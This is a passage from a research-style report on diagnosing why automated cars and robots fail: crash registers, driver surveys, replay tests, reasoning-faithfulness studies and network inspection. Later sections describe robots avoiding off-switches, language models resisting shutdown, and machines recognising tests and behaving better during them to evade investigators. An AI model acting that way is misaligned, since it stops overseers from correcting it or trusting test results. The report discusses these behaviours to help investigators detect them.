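Many of the impacts are slight. In 41 per cent of the crashes that Waymo reported (excluding those involving pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists), both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, lists the fields it publishes, which include the company, the vehicle, the road conditions, what the car hit and a written narrative, but not the cause. Companies may ask the agency to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. These three would probably help most in working out why a crash happened. Companies don't have to report mileage,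 so the register alone gives crash counts but not rates.

NHTSA uses the reports mainly to spot patterns that deserve an investigation, according to its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. In May 2026, for example, it opened an investigation after identifying 16 crashes of cars run by Avride. Some cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, and others had failed to stop for vehicles ahead or hit stationary objects. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, the agency thought the crashes might indicate both "inappropriate assertiveness" and "insufficient competence". Inappropriate assertiveness could come from a badly weighted objective, while insufficient competence is a capability failure. Sixteen crashes were not enough to establish how much each contributed.

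Other registers cover AI of every kind and rely mostly on news. The largest that Mengesha and colleagues describe belongs to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. When they wrote, it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could have led to harm. Software groups articles about the same event, and language models filter out events that don't qualify. The software processes four days of news at a time, so an event that stays in the news for weeks may appear in the register more than once.

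OECD's *Waymo Recalls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis Over AI Navigation Flaw in U.S.*, the register's entry on Waymo's construction-zone recall, shows how an entry can omit a possible cause. The manufacturer had admitted that wrong priorities might be to blame, but the entry's AI-written text mentions only the failure to recognise closures and calls it a malfunction. A researcher who counted malfunctions in this register would therefore include this case. The entry is also tagged "goal-driven organisation", but this describes the kind of task the system performs, not what went wrong.

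The AI Incident Database is smaller, with 1,460 incidents, and people edit it. Volunteers send in articles, and 123 named contributors account for most of the submissions. Its definition of an incident includes "near harm", so a dangerous manoeuvre without a collision can qualify if somebody writes about it. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to sort the incidents, normally giving it each incident's title, description, and alleged developer, deployer and victims. None of these items distinguishes an error from a misaligned objective, although a description may mention the cause.

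Both registers also depend on somebody noticing the harm and recognising it as an AI failure. Mengesha and colleagues expect them to capture dramatic events, such as a fatal robotaxi crash, and to miss harm that is slow, subtle or spread over many people. For example, the harm from a car that always leaves cyclists slightly too little room would be easy to miss, because no single pass would make the news.

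### Attempts to code incidents by cause

To learn more about causes, researchers have to read the reports and assign categories themselves. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) looks for "misalignment" in incidents at work, so its vocabulary is the closest to this report's. The study used a language model to check news reports of each incident for 12 traits in the AI, such as being imaginative when the task called for being practical. The model was also used to assess whether the incident would still have happened without the mismatch. The study found a mismatch that mattered in 179 of 214 incidents.

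An AI system can be too imaginative for a job and still aim at exactly what its designers wanted, so this result does not show that 84 per cent of incidents involved AI with goals of its own. The test is worded like a counterfactual replay, but the model judged the incidents from news articles and nobody reran them.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) covers far more incidents, 1,901 from three registers. Two of Anthropic's models coded each one for the type of risk, the AI involved, the layer of impact and the organisations responsible. The paper set out to compare the incidents with company disclosures, which doesn't require knowing whether a machine misjudged its surroundings or had the wrong priorities. Agreement between two models from one developer would also be weaker evidence than agreement between independent people, since the models may misread an article in the same way.

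People find causes hard to code too. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children, few of which are likely to concern physical decisions. To test the categories, coders independently judged 150 incidents. Their agreement was acceptable on what harm had occurred but only moderate on how the system had failed. Agreement on failures fell below the conventional standard of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement, so the researchers treat their findings about failures as provisional.

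Mengesha and colleagues asked three people whether incidents matched a description of a self-driving car causing injury or property damage. Average agreement between pairs of people was 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model agreed with the people slightly more, at 0.69. People who can't reliably agree on this are unlikely to agree, from the same articles, on the much harder question of whether the car failed to see a cone or gave it too little weight.

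None of these studies sorts incidents with cars or robots into belief errors, capability failures and misaligned objectives, so they provide no estimate of how common each is. The registers do not count "wrong goal" incidents, which is not evidence that there were none.

### What people fear

The latest national survey of American drivers' concerns about automation comes from the AAA Foundation, which questions people every summer. Its 2025 sample had 1,992 drivers, all of whom reported at least some understanding of automated vehicles. After watching a video about the levels of automation, randomly selected respondents rated a list of possible concerns, the first of which was "Technology might malfunction". These are the shares who were very or extremely concerned:

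| Concern | Car steers and controls speed, driver supervises | Car drives itself anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | 47.2% | 80.6% |
| Price | 46.8% | 71.7% |
| Hacking | 36.0% | 68.1% |
| Data privacy | 39.6% | 61.4% |

For cars that drive themselves anywhere, the list also included having no control of the driving and no longer being able to drive by hand, but not a car pursuing its own aims. People worried about that could only choose a related answer, such as malfunction or lack of control. The survey therefore can't show how many people have this worry or whether they distinguish it from the others.

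The foundation's researchers themselves use "malfunction" broadly. They suggest that concern about malfunctions probably comes partly from news coverage, such as reports of robotaxis driving past stopped school buses. Waymo attributed that behaviour partly to a wrong ranking of priorities, but to a parent at the bus stop it would look like a malfunction whatever the cause.

AAA, the motoring organisation that set up the foundation, asks more general questions in its own survey. Puma reports in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* that in early 2025, 13 per cent of US drivers said they would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle, up from 9 per cent a year earlier, and six in ten were afraid to. The foundation asks how far people trust the technology to avoid a crash, and found that trust in the two highest levels of automation had declined since 2019. These trends don't necessarily conflict,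 because the surveys cover different periods and ask different questions. Neither question covers what people think would go wrong.

Attitudes also depend on the type of vehicle. The foundation found that drivers were most comfortable with full automation in subways and trains, and that this comfort was growing, while their comfort with robotaxis, buses and personal self-driving cars declined. Part of the reason may be that a train can't steer off its track, but the survey didn't include a question about this.

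A survey could test the distinction by describing the two cars at the closed lane, one that failed to detect the cones and one that detected them but gave them too little weight. Respondents could then say which car worried them more and whether they had thought of the second possibility before.

Respondents' answers would still measure beliefs about the risk rather than the risk itself. Drivers' trust in highly automated cars fell over a period when Waymo's cars were crashing far less often than human drivers. Some respondents may not have known the crash figures. Others may have had good reason to discount them, since crash rates leave out frightening events such as a car passing a stopped school bus without hitting a child.

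## How to tell an error from a wrong goal in practice

People can't tell an error from a wrong goal using crash totals and news reports, so someone has to test the machine or a copy of its software. This table lists five tests and the result you would usually expect from each kind of failure.

| Test | Belief error | Capability failure | Misspecified objective | Misgeneralised objective | Instrumental goal |
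|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay the event with the false belief corrected | Behaviour stops | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues, unless the correction makes the goal useless |
| Raise the stakes but keep the evidence the same | More caution, as designed | Attempts more caution but still fails | Too little change | Responds only to what it learned to pursue | Changes with what the machine stands to gain |
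| Score the machine on the suspected goal | Poor | Poor | Good, by the formula as written | Good, even in new places | Good, and it finds another way when blocked |
| Sort many failures by direction | Scattered, unless a sensor is biased | Mostly scattered | Lean one way | Lean towards the learned goal | Lean towards staying on or keeping control |
| Repair one thing at a time | Better perception ends it | Only more skill ends it | New priorities end it | More varied training ends it | Blocking one route leads to another |

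All of these have exceptions, so an investigator should want at least two tests that agree.

### Replaying the decision

A counterfactual replay with the false estimate corrected would tell the two cars at the closed lane apart, because only the one with the wrong priorities would still drive in. Replay can also separate motives that produce the same act. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving car that enters a junction without the right of way because another car is signalling a right turn. The other car goes straight on and they collide. The first car may have relied on the signal, as many human drivers would. It may have been impatient, with no regard for the risk. Or its makers may have designed it to get into crashes, perhaps for insurance fraud. The careful car and the crash-seeking car would give the same explanation in words, that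 driving on probably wouldn't cause a crash and would bring the car closer to its goal, but two what-if questions tell all three cars apart.

| | Careful | Impatient | Crash-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could a different turn signal have made it wait? | Yes | No | No |
| If it had arrived first and the other car wasn't signalling, would it have waited? | No | No | Yes |

Judson and colleagues built a tool that starts from the car's logs and translates the car's program into logic. A solver can then check every case in a range, such as every position of the other car between two points, while ordinary tests would cover only a few. The method needs the program itself and a lot of computing power, and they demonstrated it on a simulated car in a laboratory.

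Correcting only one thing can mislead an engineer when two things are wrong. In the 
car discussed earlier, the estimate and the penalty were each 30 per cent of what they should be. If the expected penalty must reach 50 per cent of its proper level to keep the car out, correcting the estimate alone raises it only to 30 per cent. The car's decision doesn't change, and the engineer wrongly concludes that perception was fine. If 20 per cent is enough, either correction works, so whichever one the engineer tries first looks like the whole cause. Replaying the decision four times, with neither corrected, only the estimate corrected, only the penalty corrected, and both corrected, would reveal what happened in either case.

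Replays also become less reliable the longer they run, because once the car takes a different path, the recording no longer shows what other drivers would have done. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) handles what-if questions about another vehicle by sampling alternative journeys from a model of traffic, so the accuracy of its answers depends on the accuracy of that model.

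Anthropic found that the task its language models were doing seemed to shape what they believed, so an engineer who corrects a language model's false belief should also check whether it comes back.

### Stakes, competence and direction

The second test changes how much harm a wrong choice would do. An engineer could set the car's estimated chance of a lane closure at 5 per cent, then run the drive once with empty barrels behind the cones and once with road workers there. A car with the intended priorities should accept less risk in the second run. If it enters the lane both times, it may give the workers too little weight. The engineer has to set the estimate by hand because a car that relied on its cameras and missed the cones would also enter both times, however much weight it gave the workers.

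An engineer can test for an instrumental goal by varying what the machine stands to gain. A robot that avoids its off-switch because it has a parcel to deliver should stop avoiding it after the delivery, just as language models accepted a shutdown once they had submitted their answers. If the robot still avoids the switch, the delivery can't be the whole explanation.

A machine that has a goal should usually be good at reaching it. The researchers who trained mice in mazes checked this by scoring them on reaching the corner instead of the cheese. Someone who suspects that a delivery robot is heading for green signs can block its usual path to one and see whether it finds another. If it just stops, it more likely has a habit or lacks a skill, although a robot could also pursue a wrong goal badly. The main danger is choosing the suspected goal after seeing the behaviour, because any behaviour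 fits some goal perfectly. The investigator should write the goal down before testing it in places where the machine has never worked.

The direction of the failures matters because random misreadings should make a car too risky sometimes and too cautious at other times, while a low weight on safety makes it too risky every time. If an investigator had 20 failures from 20 different situations, and each was equally likely to be too risky or too cautious, the chance of 17 or more being too risky would be about 1 in 780.

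A lean towards risky or over-cautious failures suggests a shared cause, but that cause may be a sensor that always reads low. The system's priorities become the better explanation if the lean appears by day and by night, with different sensors and different hazards. A lean can also appear because some failures are noticed more often than others. Risky failures lead to crashes and police citations, whereas hardly anyone notices a car that brakes for nothing on an empty road, so the investigator has to search the logs for over-cautious failures too. A lean towards caution may also be deliberate, since designers generally want a car to stop when the situation is unclear.

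### One repair at a time

A repair works as an experiment only if it changes one thing, and Waymo's construction-zone update changed more than one. To find out which change made the difference, a company can run each half of the repair separately in simulation, on the recorded drives, without putting half-repaired cars on the road.

Even a clear result can mislead. According to Waymo, either of two repairs would have ended the school-bus fault, so the success of one would not have ruled out the problem the other addressed. A rare fault can also seem fixed when it isn't. If a car goes wrong in one construction zone in 1,000 and the repair does nothing, the car has a 37 per cent chance of getting through the next 1,000 zones without a mistake. The chance of getting through about 3,000 is 5 per cent.

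Sometimes the behaviour returns in another form after a repair. For example, engineers might close off a corridor where nobody can reach a robot's switch, and the robot might then start spending its time in the lift, where the switch is also out of reach. That would be a sign that the repair had left the robot's goal in place, especially if it happened more than once.

### What driving models write about their decisions

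Some newer driving models write out their reasoning before they choose a path. This text could help an investigator make up for the lack of readable numbers in an end-to-end network, but only if it is true and the path depends on it. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes some models that produce the text and the path from the same visual features, without the path explicitly drawing on the text.

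*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) examined 150 pieces of reasoning from Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from Nvidia, each paired with the path the model produced. A third of the reasoning was unreliable, mostly because it misdescribed the scene, for example by placing a vehicle directly ahead when it was in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable pieces, 26 didn't match the path. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning, but it doesn't show what caused it. Yu and colleagues chose the pairs to cover many kinds of situation, so these rates don't describe ordinary driving.

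Researchers test whether a driving model's path depends on its written reasoning by editing the reasoning and leaving the images unchanged. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They rewrote the reasoning to call for a different manoeuvre and subtracted the effect of merely paraphrasing it. In Alpamayo 1.5, the strongest rewrite changed the path 19 per cent as much as blanking out the cameras did. In two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, the path depended more on whether there was any proper text than on what the text meant.

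They also checked whether the path went the way the text indicated. When AutoVLA's text named left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. For Alpamayo 1.5, the two matched in 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. AutoVLA's text thus usually matched its path, even though the path depended little on the text. The test may understate how often Alpamayo's path matched its text, because a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend can still end up to the right of where it was first pointing. Yu and colleagues faced the same problem, and their automatic checks became more accurate when they measured paths against the lane.

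Manalu and colleagues came closest to a counterfactual replay. They took an object that a model had cited in its reasoning and erased it from the model's camera images. The model no longer mentioned the object in its new reasoning, but its new path did not always follow that reasoning.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, found that ORION's text usually agreed with its speed changes, but the text's meaning didn't cause them. They took a passage of reasoning that had led ORION to brake and inserted it throughout another drive, which shortened the planned path at 81.9 per cent of steps. The same words in random order did so at 81.4 per cent of steps, and the word "depicts", repeated, did so at 90.4 per cent. An investigator who only compared text with behaviour would have trusted ORION's explanations most.

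Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of its reasoning text. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted a false report of a car on an empty road, it travelled 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds. A false report that the road was clear made it hit a simulated pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials, but it always stopped when it used its own reasoning. The same report had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. These effects are probably larger than they would be on real roads, because the simulator's images were unfamiliar to the model and may have made it rely more on text. Reasoning that guides a car is better evidence of why the car acted, but a mistake in it can cause a crash.

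*Lost in Fog* (2026) reports 15,968 tests with degraded sensor data on an earlier version, Alpamayo R1. The path moved by 21.8 metres on average when the stated reason changed, and by 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. A change in the stated reason could therefore serve as a warning. This doesn't show that the change in reason caused the path to move, since poor images could have altered both separately.

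Such comparisons also have a formal limit. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) prove that a model whose decisions are made entirely through its reasoning would pass every perfect check of consistency between scene, text and path. But a model that works out its path some other way could pass them too. In their study of 200 samples from the Alpamayo family, further training often improved the path even where the reasoning had stayed the same or got worse.

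### Correcting what a machine writes

If a false statement in a model's written reasoning causes bad behaviour, correcting the statement should improve the behaviour. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, trained a second model to spot when the first model's reasoning was going wrong and steer the wording as the first model wrote. In Alpamayo 1.5, this raised the share of correct reasoning from 75.9 to 90.0 per cent and cut the collision rate by 30.4 per cent on a set of difficult simulated drives, so at least some of the mistakes in the text had been contributing to the bad driving.

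The same method gave a different result on DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm. Its written statements about whether it was holding an object went from 69.3 to 90.2 per cent correct, but its success at tasks hardly changed over 1,509 episodes. Evidently, those statements didn't guide the gripper.

Yet DeepThinkVLA acts on some of what it writes. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) gave it instructions that named the wrong object. When they then supplied the reasoning it would have written for the right object, it recovered 47.8 percentage points of lost success. The two results are compatible, because in Trinh and colleagues' tasks the arm could learn what to do only from language, whereas an arm can detect from its cameras whether it is holding something. An investigator therefore can't assume that a machine that acts on one kind of statement acts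 on every kind.

### Reading the network itself

Besides the text, engineers can examine a network's internal activity, the numbers that pass between its layers. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) examined this activity in five robot models that take instructions. A simple classifier given the activity in the late layers identified the kind of instruction with over 99 per cent accuracy. But the models often ignored the instruction when the scene suggested a task. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 96.7 per cent of 30 trials. So finding that a car's network had registered a road worker would not prove that the worker influenced the car's path.

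Grant and colleagues tested what does influence the movement by copying activity recorded during one task into a run of another. π0.5 then followed the first task's path in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 simulated episodes. The researchers repeated this on a physical arm after moving the recorded object 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials the arm went to the object's old position, where it closed on empty air or picked up whatever block was there. Without the copied activity, it went to the object's new position.

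The copied activity therefore seems to encode a place to move to rather than an object to fetch, which is closer to a stored movement than to a goal. This applies only to the copied layers. The ordinary arm could find the moved object, so some other part of the network must normally update the movement.

A model's internal activity can also help predict a failure without explaining it. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a small language model that often tried to use buttons and search boxes that weren't on a web page. Before the model wrote anything, a classifier using its internal activity ranked a bad action as riskier than a good one about 80 per cent of the time. Adjusting the activity corrected 85 per cent of the bad actions but spoiled 7 per cent of the good ones. Much of this effect disappeared when the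 researchers slightly changed how the prompt presented the page's options, and they could not trace the fault to a few parts of the network. Explaining why a robot approached a person will probably be harder than explaining why this model tried to use a search box that didn't exist.

### Machines that behave differently under test

Replays, stakes tests and trial repairs are reliable only if a machine behaves the same way in a test as it does at work. Suppose a system could recognise a test and behave better during it. It would stop the behaviour in the replay with a corrected belief and show proper caution in the stakes test, and any repair would appear to work. It would also score badly on the suspected goal, because it would not be pursuing that goal during the test. The investigator would then blame a sensor and send the machine back to work.

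Sorting past failures by direction would be more reliable, because it uses records of ordinary operation. Examining internal activity might also help, but only if engineers knew what to look for.

A machine may behave differently in tests and in real use without deceiving anyone. Simulated images differ from real ones, and a network may drive differently for that reason alone. A planner that only adds up penalties has no concept of a test, but a general language model does, and several language models in the earlier experiments wrote about whether their situation was real. The best available check is to compare a machine's behaviour in tests with records of its behaviour in similar real situations. A large difference needs an explanation before anyone relies on the test results.

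### Who holds the logs

The manufacturer normally has the logs, the software and the simulator, and the law gives outsiders access to only some of them. An ordinary car's crash recorder is little help. The European rules for these recorders, published on EUR-Lex, exclude location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event from the data.

California requires more of automated cars. A state bill on LegiScan calls for a separate device that stores sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a draft of rules the department has since adopted, describes the device more narrowly, as recording technical information about the status and operation of the sensors. That could reveal a failed lidar, but not necessarily how the software interpreted data from a working one. A car that drives through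 a closed lane without hitting anything would not trigger this requirement.

The draft also requires companies applying for a permit to describe what led to certain braking events. These descriptions could help outsiders find failures caused by excessive caution, though the companies write them. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* reports that police can now cite a company for its cars' moving violations, which creates an independent record of how the cars behave.

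International rules may soon provide evidence about what a car detected. On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Vehicles must have a data storage system, and safety-relevant data must be available for oversight (UN News, 2026). An April proposal would require camera images from seven seconds before to seven seconds after a triggering event (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The group working on the recorders had already agreed on definitions for detected objects (GlobalAutoRegs, *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving*, 2026). The final text, UN Regulation No. 185, includes late changes to the recording specifications (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), so the details may differ.

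If a recorder lists the objects a car detected, an outsider can check whether the cones were among them. If the cones are missing, a belief error is the likely explanation. If they are listed, the outsider still has to find out how much weight the software gave them, which the list doesn't include.

Outsiders can use recordings, witness videos and police citations to establish what a car did and often whether its sensors were working. They can't run a counterfactual replay without the manufacturer's software. A regulator could choose the event and the values to change, and require the company to run the replay and hand over the raw results. The company wouldn't have to share its code, but the regulator would need some way to confirm that the replay used the same software version as the car.
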